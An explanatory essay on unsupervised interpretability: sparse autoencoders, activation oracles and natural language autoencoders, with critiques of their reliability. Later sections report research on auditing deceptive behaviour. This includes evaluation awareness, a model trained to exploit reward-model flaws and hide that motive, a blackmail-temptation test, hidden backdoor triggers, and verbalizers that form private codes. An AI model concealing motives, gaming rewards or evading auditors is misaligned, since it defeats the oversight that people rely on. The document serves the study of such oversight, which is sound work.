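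These errors occur because no unsupervised method can identify variables without assumptions. A variable is identifiable if no other solution fits the data and the stated assumptions equally well.

Suppose the robot's activations depend on the dust on the floor, z₁, and the temperature of the room, z₂. The two are independent, and each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Now define two mixtures:

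u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The probability of a pair of Gaussian values depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre, and a rotation leaves that distance unchanged. For example, (1, 1) becomes (1.41, 0), and the squares add up to 2 both times. The mixtures are therefore also independent Gaussians with the same mean and variance. Any formula that computes the activations from dust and temperature can be rewritten to compute the same activations from u₁ and u₂. Researchers therefore can't tell from the activations which pair is right, however many they collect.

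Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is not peculiar to Gaussians. For any two or more independent variables with a probability density, infinitely many alternative sets have the same distribution and can produce the same data, although every new variable depends on every old one. The theorem does not make the task hopeless in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but the method has to assume that structure. Four common assumptions would each rule out the rotated pair:

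| Assumption | Why the rotated pair fails |
|---|---|
| Sparsity: few variables are active at once | If only the first variable is active, (5, 0) becomes (3.54, −3.54), so the rotated description needs two active variables. |
| Independence, with variables that are not Gaussian | Take two fair coins worth 1 or −1. After the rotation, one value is zero exactly when the other is not, so the two are no longer independent. |
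| Change over time: each variable depends only on its own past | If dust correlates at 0.1 with its previous value and temperature at 0.9, then u₁ has a correlation of 0.4 with the next value of u₂. |
| Known interventions: somebody changes one variable alone | If somebody spills dust and the temperature stays the same, both u₁ and u₂ change. |

Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few variables are active at a time. Independent component analysis, an older statistical method, assumes that the variables are statistically independent, but its guarantee of recovering them generally fails if they are combined nonlinearly. Methods for video can use assumptions about how variables change over time. Another approach relies on changing one variable at a time, which is difficult when nobody has identified the variable.

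Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six such methods, on seven sets of images with known underlying factors, such as shape and position. The random starting values and training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did. They found no reliable way to identify the good networks without labels.

Researchers can edit a network's activations and watch the output, which gives them evidence that the theorem leaves out. If the robot's suction depends on dust alone, changing either u₁ or u₂ affects it, but changing z₂ does not. This favours the original pair only if we also assume that each behaviour depends on few variables.

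Sparsity may not be enough for sparse autoencoders either. According to Barez and colleagues, classical guarantees also require the directions to be nearly perpendicular, and in large language models they probably are not. One recent remedy fine-tunes the language model together with the autoencoder and forces the autoencoder's directions apart. This makes the features easier to recover, but they describe the altered model and may not describe the original.

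### Different starting values, different features

If an autoencoder recovered the network's true variables, a second one trained on the same activations should recover them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the sixth layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired each feature in the first with one in the second to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

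The autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30%.

These percentages depend on the design. Autoencoders with the penalty on feature strength shared a larger fraction of their features than top-k ones did, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller autoencoders with this penalty found that over 90% of features were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it. Barez and colleagues note that broad groups of related features may be more stable than individual ones.

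If researchers trained several autoencoders and kept only the features that recur, they would lose some that make sense. One feature that appeared in only one of two autoencoders responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted its activity well. The most similar feature in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. A variable's absence from one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it. Recurrence doesn't prove that a feature is real either, because two autoencoders can make the same mistake about variables that always occur together.

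### Autoencoders and the game board

Researchers can test autoencoders on board games, because they know the true position after every move. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders on each of two models' activations: Othello-GPT's and those of a similar model trained on 16 million human chess games. They found features for a knight on a particular square, for a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and for moves that answer a check by creating a pin.

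The researchers listed every combination of piece and square, which gave 768 properties for chess and 128 for Othello. They then treated each feature as a detector for each property and calculated its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations in which the property is present) and recall (the share of the property's occurrences in which the feature is active). Coverage is the F1 score of the best feature for each property, averaged over all properties. For board reconstruction, they used every feature with a precision of at least 95% to rebuild the whole position, then calculated the F1 score of the result.

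| Measure | SAE, untrained model | SAE, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The low scores on untrained models show that the features depend on what the models learned. The difference between coverage and reconstruction suggests that several narrow features often each detect part of the same property. A feature that is active on 30% of the boards with a knight on f3, and on no other boards, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.3, and an F1 score of 0.46. A few such features, each for a different kind of position, could together detect the knight every time.

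The probes did better on every measure. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the autoencoders miss some of the information in the activations. But the probes had labels for the properties in the test, while the autoencoders had none. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes and other supervised methods for concepts researchers have already chosen, and autoencoders for exploring what else a model may represent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) with the same advice in its title, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*.

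This reply is reasonable, but it leaves no way to score the discovery of new variables. Othello-GPT also represents which discs the last move flipped, but that variable is not among the 128 properties, so an autoencoder could get the same score whether it captured or missed it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on researchers' preconceptions. They also took activations only from the moment before White's move, because the features tracked "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. They could plan for this only because earlier researchers had discovered it.

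Measures that don't use a list of named properties can miss real differences between autoencoders. When Karvonen and colleagues doubled the number of features from 4,096 to 8,192, the usual label-free measures, sparsity and how well the model works with the reconstructed activations, stayed about the same. The measures based on named board properties improved, and without them the researchers would have had no sign that the larger autoencoders captured more of the board.

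The same problem arises with scientific models, where nobody has a full list of the variables. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue that finding the right variables is a central part of scientific discovery, whereas standard methods for inferring causes start from a fixed set. They report that autoencoders trained on models of proteins recovered well-established concepts, such as the sites where other molecules bind. These results count as successes because biologists already knew the concepts. Studies of models trained on single cells were less encouraging. One analysis found that their attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpreting a model reveals facts about the model that may not be true of the world, and that researchers should build the search for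 explanatory variables into training.

### Searching for belief states in Gemma

Researchers can also look for a characteristic shape instead of a single direction. As Shai and colleagues found in small transformers, beliefs about three hidden states fill a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for such shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text, without deciding in advance what the corners would mean. The search has four steps:

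1. Take an existing autoencoder with 16,384 features for layer 20, and sort its decoder directions into 512 or 768 groups so that each group lies close to a space of few dimensions.
2. For each group, keep only the part of the activation that its features contribute. Fit shapes with different numbers of corners, describing each activation as a weighted average of the corners.
3. Keep the groups for which three or more corners fit well and further corners add little.
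4. Test whether the weights help to predict what the model will write next.

Levinson first tested the method on a model whose hidden processes he knew. He trained a small transformer on sequences that combined the outputs of five independent processes, three of them versions of Mess3, so each symbol carried information about all five. The search found a separate group of features for each process. The groups predicted the correct beliefs on new data with R² values from 0.31 to 0.89, averaging 0.61. These figures come from the best of many settings, and Gemma has no known process to guide that choice.

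In Gemma, the search produced 13 candidate groups of 4 to 26 features each. Eleven had three corners and two had four. For comparison, Levinson sorted the features into random groups of the same sizes, and three of these passed the same geometric screening.

A triangle alone is weak evidence of a belief, because separate features can also produce a triangle. Suppose one feature responds to headlines, another to dialogue and a third to computer code. Plotted together, they form three corners, even if the model never divides probability between possibilities. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. If the triangle is an artefact, the best single feature should predict the next word as well as the position in the triangle does. If the model assigns 60% probability to one state and 40% to another, the position should carry information that no single feature has.

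He therefore took the 50 possible next tokens (words or parts of words) whose probabilities varied most, and predicted each probability once from the position and once from the best single feature. He did this separately for activations near the corners and in the interior. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one of these two tests, and two passed both. None of the random groups passed according to the paper's results and text, but the caption to the results mentions one that did.

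Levinson treats the contrast between five passes and none as his central result, but three random groups are too few to support much. If passing were unrelated to whether a group was genuine, and five of the 16 groups passed, all three random ones would fail 29% of the time. The comparison with a single feature also favours the position, which consists of at least two independent numbers. Comparing the position with the best pair of features would be a stricter test.

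The group that Levinson highlights has six features, and its corners appear to stand for the third, first and second person. He pushed activations towards each corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner. This group had the highest score, 0.419, but one of the random groups reached 0.358. The judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text. Inside the triangle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most, position also predicted worse than the best single feature. Levinson calls his findings preliminary and says that confirming them would require texts whose hidden state researchers can reliably establish.

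### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers another way to check a discovery, since a useful concept should help somebody play better. AlphaZero learned by playing itself, without human games, and became far stronger than any person. McGrath and colleagues (2022) showed that its network represents human-like chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, note that that work looked mostly for concepts people already had and did not consider sequences of moves. They set out to find concepts that AlphaZero has but people don't.

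They used AlphaZero's own preferences in place of labels. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations, chooses one and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the choice, such as making the pieces more active, and that a direction in the activations represents it. For each case, they looked for the sparsest non-zero vector v for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

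at every step, where z⁺ is an activation from the chosen line of play and z⁻ one from a rejected line. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They first checked the approach on concepts with human labels. The inequality held in 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces and in about 92% for a standard set of strategic themes, but in only about 76% for concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish.

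To find advanced concepts, the researchers used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on random AlphaZero positions improved much less, so the gain did not come only from extra training. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

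The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from top-level human games through the network. In the layer they used most, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games spanned 7,857, even though the raw positions were about equally varied. The researchers kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

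The novelty filter compares games using two sets of activations, both from AlphaZero's network, so it can show that a pattern is unusual in human play but not that no human understands it. Grandmasters might know an idea but rarely get to use it.

In the final test, four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then took a second test, on which all four improved. In one example position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles.

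The higher scores mean the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. That is probably real progress, given how strong AlphaZero is, and it means people can learn something from directions nobody had labelled. But the players may have learned a more general lesson, such as to consider quiet regrouping moves, rather than the particular concept behind each direction. The student networks provide better evidence on this point, because the researchers could compare them with students trained on random positions. Four players are also a small sample, and they may generalise from a few examples better than most people.

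### Putting a name to a feature

Schut and colleagues taught their concepts through examples, so they could leave them unnamed. Most other applications, such as a report on what a model has detected, need a description. In the usual procedure, which Barez and colleagues describe, researchers collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, and a person or a language model states what those inputs have in common. The autoencoder had spared researchers from choosing the variables, but whoever writes the description has to choose again, by picking one of the many things the examples share and expressing it in existing words.

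Suppose the strongest activations of feature 3 in the vacuum cleaner all come from recordings with a rug. A researcher names it "rug", but the feature may track whether the wheels are turning slowly. Recordings in which thick dust or a weak battery slows the wheels on a bare floor would reveal the difference, but the dataset may not include any. Stand-in variables cause a similar problem in supervised probing, where the researcher starts with a name and may find the wrong variable for it.

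Researchers can at least test a description of a feature. Paulo and Belrose scored each description from 0 to 1 on how well it distinguished 100 texts that activated the feature from 100 that did not, and the average was 0.72. A low score shows that a description is bad, but two different descriptions can both score highly if they fit all 200 texts. Barez and colleagues also recommend intervening on the feature itself. Removing it should remove its concept from the model's responses, activating it should produce the concept, and nothing else should change. Because all these tests start from a proposed concept, they can show that a name is wrong but don't provide a better one.

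Two methods of naming the same structure can give very different results, as they did for Levinson's six-feature group. One language model read texts from near the corners and described them in terms of grammatical person. Another had named each feature separately, using that feature's own examples. The feature that accounts for 97% of the activity at the "first-person" corner is labelled "references to non-profit organizations and charitable donations". The feature that accounts for 99% at the "third-person" corner is labelled as code-related terms and programming concepts.

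## Turning activations into plain language without labels

A sparse autoencoder produces candidate features without labels, but someone still has to put each feature into words. A text decoder combines the two steps. It is a language model that takes in an activation from another model, the target model, and writes about it in ordinary sentences. Researchers train some text decoders on questions with known answers, and others by checking how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the text.

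### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a text decoder that answers questions. To train one, researchers need activations paired with questions and correct answers. They might tell the target model to discuss paradoxes in quantum mechanics, record an activation later in the conversation, and ask the oracle how the assistant engages the user. They know the answer should mention quantum paradoxes because they gave the instruction.

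Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe a training set of about a million examples. Some are questions about the target model's instructions, some are yes-or-no questions, and some are questions about the words around the position where researchers recorded the activation. Answers to the last kind come from the text itself, so nobody has to label them by hand. But people could state every answer in the set before training began. An oracle is in effect a supervised probe that accepts any question, and a researcher who asks it about an unfamiliar variable has to hope that its training generalises.

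The oracle's prompt contains placeholder words. At an early layer, the researchers add the target model's activation h to the oracle's own activation r at each placeholder:

r′ = r + s (‖r‖ / ‖h‖) h

The strength s is normally 1. If r is (0, 10) and h is (3, 4), the result is (6, 18). The rescaling gives the added part the same length as r, which keeps the oracle's input in the range used during training.

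### Secret words as a test

Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned models to give hints about a secret word without writing it. An oracle can get such a word only from the activations, which makes its answers easy to grade. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 questions for each oracle and method. Random guessing among the 20 words would be right 5% of the time.

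Researchers tested whether an oracle's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. Agreement was a better measure. To calculate it, the researchers asked the same question 20 times with some randomness and took the share of the most common answer. One oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, but agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

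The oracles did best when the researchers gave up free answers and scored each of the 20 words directly. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

| Oracle | Accuracy, free answers | Accuracy, list of words | AUROC, free answers | AUROC, list of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 65% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.72 | 0.92 |
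| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.96 |

When the oracles answered freely and were wrong, they almost never named any of the 20 words. They wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. On the same questions, scoring the 20 words found the right one between a third and half of the time, so the oracles had extracted more information from the activations than their written answers contained.

An auditor looking for something unforeseen has no list of possible answers, and an incomplete list can mislead. Suppose an oracle gives "blue", the right answer, a probability of 10%, "moon" 2% and "ship" 0.5%. If the list contains only "moon" and "ship", the method picks "moon" with a confidence of 2/2.5, or 80%. Torrielli and colleagues call the case with neither a list nor labelled examples the hardest and the most important for auditing. Agreement among the oracle's answers still helps there, but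 it measures only consistency, so an oracle that misread an activation the same way every time would look certain. Even when the oracle answered freely, the question could include the hint that there was a secret word to find.

### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training repeats four steps:

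1. Run the frozen target model on a text and record an activation h from a middle or late layer.
2. Put h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and let the verbalizer write a description z.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which has no other information about h, and let it produce an estimate ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

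The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Like R², it is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always producing the average.

When the researchers started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. They therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read hundreds of thousands of text snippets and listed the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The researchers trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

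The second stage needs no labels, but the first gives the verbalizer a teacher's vocabulary and guesses about what matters. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

### What auditors found with them

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before vodka, the most obvious Russian cue, appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an oracle would have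 been less useful here because nobody would have thought to ask it whether the user seemed Russian. If they had asked, a "yes" might have been a guess prompted by the question.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something the model used. When Opus 4.6 was halfway through a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time.

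That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second test, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included code that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit contained no instruction to choose one. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

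The most important application in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) was detecting evaluation awareness. For each conversation, the researchers decoded 50 random positions in the model's response and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test. They flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations with users.

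Nobody knows how often the model suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the flags moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the rate of flagged conversations, steering it away lowered the rate, and making the test prompts more realistic never raised it. The absolute percentages mean little because they depend on the number of positions sampled. If one description in 1,000 referred to a test by mistake, independently of the others, then sampling 50 descriptions per conversation would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, of conversations. Sampling can also miss references to a test. When a test tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer conversations than the model's own written statements did.

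In another experiment, an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained the model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit those flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools.

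The NLA was not trained on those documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on them. Some of the answer may therefore have come from what that model learned from the documents instead of from the activation. The answer is still useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence about what a particular activation contains. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from an NLA for a later layer mentioned some of the odd habits but not the reward models behind them.

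### What good reconstruction proves

A high FVE means that the reconstructor can recover most of the activation from the text, but the text may still make false claims or leave out variables. In the vacuum cleaner's six activations, the distance from the dock accounts for 91% of the variation and the door for 9%. If the verbalizer writes only about the distance, the reconstructor can restore the distance, use the average for the door, and reach an FVE of 0.91. If the verbalizer also writes "The door is open" every time, the claim is false half the time, but the reconstructor can learn to ignore it and the FVE stays at 0.91.

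A confabulation is a fluent claim that nothing in the activation or its input supports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many in their descriptions of activations. For a text about Korean historical records, the description named a source that the text did not mention. On Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about other details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more reliable. These checks cover only claims about the input, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

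Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims in descriptions from an NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also failed to detect a topic in most cases where it was known to be in the activation. Based on probes, the activation appeared to contain much more about the general topic than about specific facts, so the verbalizer may have been inventing details around a correct theme.

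Reconstruction can also depend on a false claim. If the verbalizer writes "The rug is red" whenever the door is open, the reconstructor can learn that "red" means an open door and rebuild the activation accurately, but a person reading the sentence is misled about the rug. Dingeto calls this a private code, and found such codes in all five standard training runs on small models with artificial texts. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not been trained with the verbalizer, the share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still helped.

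Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the verbalizers did not rely on exact wording. But a French translation of "The rug is red" preserves the false claim, so this check would miss a code that uses false claims, and swapping the reconstructor is the better test.

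### Starting from false descriptions

In summer 2026, researchers tested how much an NLA depends on its teacher by training NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B and changing only what Claude wrote for the warm start. In the first version, every description ended with a call to destroy Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

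In the most revealing version, they told Claude to make every statement false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, for example, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. They compared this NLA with one that had a normal warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims that each made about 1,000 new texts:

| Warm start | FVE before RL | FVE after RL | True claims before RL | True claims after RL |
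|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Someone who saw only the FVE could not have told which one made more true claims. Even the normal NLA became less truthful as its reconstructions improved.

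One explanation is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a small part of the description. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it was instructed to lie, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about that last word reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have acted as a private code, varying with the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn.

The experiment used one small, older model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own training set-up for that model. Its best NLA produced far less truthful descriptions than the NLA for Opus 4.6, even though the Opus NLA had a lower FVE of 0.61. The percentages may therefore not apply to larger models, but the comparison still shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee true descriptions.

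Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found the same trend in more models. They retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and had a language model check each claim against the source text. A combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims on Claude models. The difference could come from the models or from how the judges counted claims. A claim can also describe the activation correctly without support in the source text, as with the plan to rhyme with "rabbit".

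The descriptions in this study became more informative at the same time. A second judge, which saw only the description, got better at telling similar texts apart, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". An NLA can thus give a reader both more correct information and more false claims as training continues.

### Information that earns no reward

Lek and colleagues also proved that the standard objective can fail to reward a true and informative statement. Suppose an activation H is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The reconstructor must answer with a vector u of length 1. If μ is the average of the activations that fit the description, its lowest possible expected error is

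min E‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The four activations average zero, so the error without a description is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the remaining two, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), also average zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and noise changes it to (0.5, 0.6). The nearest of the four candidates is (0, 1), which is wrong. If the description is "horizontal", the nearest remaining candidate is (1, 0). The description now reduces the error, so the verbalizer gets a reward.

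| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard NLA | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Classification accuracy measures how well a judge can answer questions about the source text from the description alone. Flow-NLA kept this accuracy and reduced confabulation, but most of its claims were still unsupported. The new objective rewards descriptions that help predict the activation, and a false claim can still help predict it.

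### Rewarding true claims directly

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Claude Opus 4.8 reward claims that matched the text, or the target model's likely continuations of it, and penalise those that did not. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. For example, one text announced a Korean language event with gift cards from Cornell. The ordinary natural language autoencoder (NLA) wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward from the start called it an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is safer but less informative. Applying the reward only for the last 50 steps made claims substantially more accurate with little extra vagueness.

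The judge could not check claims about the model's inner state, so it neither rewarded nor penalised them. It is unknown whether greater accuracy about the text carries over to these claims, which are the ones an auditor most needs the method for.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model. It adds small linear probes during training and rewards the model for keeping chosen words decodable from its activations. On the small model Pythia-160M, the share of words in an NLA's output that were true rose from 6% to 44%, and a separate probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of about 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. The probe had no advantage for words that nobody had chosen in advance, so RECAP only makes variables easier to verify if researchers have already named them.

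### Knowledge that the model cannot report

Bazzani and Mossing also provide the best evidence that NLAs reveal something a model cannot state itself. They gave Qwen3-8B English essays by native speakers of nine different languages, blog posts by authors of various ages, and prose from several historical periods. They asked the model to identify each attribute, using 32 wordings, once with the document and once with only NLA descriptions of its own activations. For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions.

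The documents contained the necessary clues, since Claude Opus 4.8 could infer the attributes from them much more accurately. Qwen3-8B had evidently extracted some of this information to predict the next word but could not use it to answer a direct question. The researchers could check the results because the collections recorded who wrote each text and when. All three attributes also have ordinary names.

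Bazzani and Mossing then tracked scores on several tests through training. All rose during the first 100 steps. After that, scores for recovering secret words mostly kept rising, but they fell for identifying a text's historical period and for mentioning a method that the model might have used to solve a mathematics problem. Reconstruction improved throughout. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer replaced information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor, such as quotations from the text.

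The results of their secret-word tests also depended heavily on which layer and position researchers examined. For six of the words, an NLA recovered the word more often from an earlier layer than from the layer it had trained on. Descriptions mentioned secret words far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. An auditor who chose another layer or position might wrongly conclude that the model had no secret.

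### Concepts that have no words

A text bottleneck has room for new concepts. A description of 150 tokens, each chosen from 100,000, can take 10⁷⁵⁰ forms. The verbalizer could describe an unnamed concept by combining familiar words, as in "the discs that the last move flipped", which a person would understand. It could give examples, which a person might understand. It could also use an existing word in a new sense, which would probably mislead a person.

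The objective does not distinguish among these. If an unnamed variable accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations, leaving it out lowers the FVE by only 0.01, and today's NLAs already leave out 20% to 40% of the variation. The warm start also favours concepts that the teacher could name. A researcher could look for the missing variable in the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, but would again be searching numbers for structure.

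The tests described here don't settle whether an NLA can convey an unnamed concept, because secret words, native languages and hidden motives all have names. Researchers could test this more fairly by training a model to use an artificial variable that takes a long rule to define, then checking whether people who read only the NLA's descriptions can predict the variable's value in new cases.

Some of what a model represents may also be out of reach because the model cannot put it into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied the division between what a model can and cannot verbalize in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They compare it with how people can report and reason with only a small part of what goes on in their brains. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that their tool, the Jacobian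 lens, is used to find concepts that an activation is "poised to verbalize". It measures the activation's effect on the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the result as a reportable part of the activations within a band of intermediate layers.

On a hopeful reading, this part of the activations matters most for oversight. Claude could use a representation of France there to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked this part, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more demanding reasoning abilities. If a plan to deceive people needs that kind of reasoning, at least some of the plan should pass through representations that correspond to words.

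But in the same experiment, Claude could still speak fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, so much of its processing takes place outside the reportable part. A world model could be there too if the network updates it automatically, as Othello-GPT may do with its board. The experiment shows that demanding reasoning needs reportable representations, but it doesn't rule out that such reasoning also uses unreportable ones. And because the lens finds concepts through their effect on the model's words, it is poorly suited to finding concepts that don't affect those words.

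An NLA may be able to decode information that a model cannot report. Qwen3-8B could not reliably name a writer's native language from an essay, but descriptions of its activations helped it do so. Backdoors may be harder to decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other techniques can detect it, and they do not know whether an NLA would find it.
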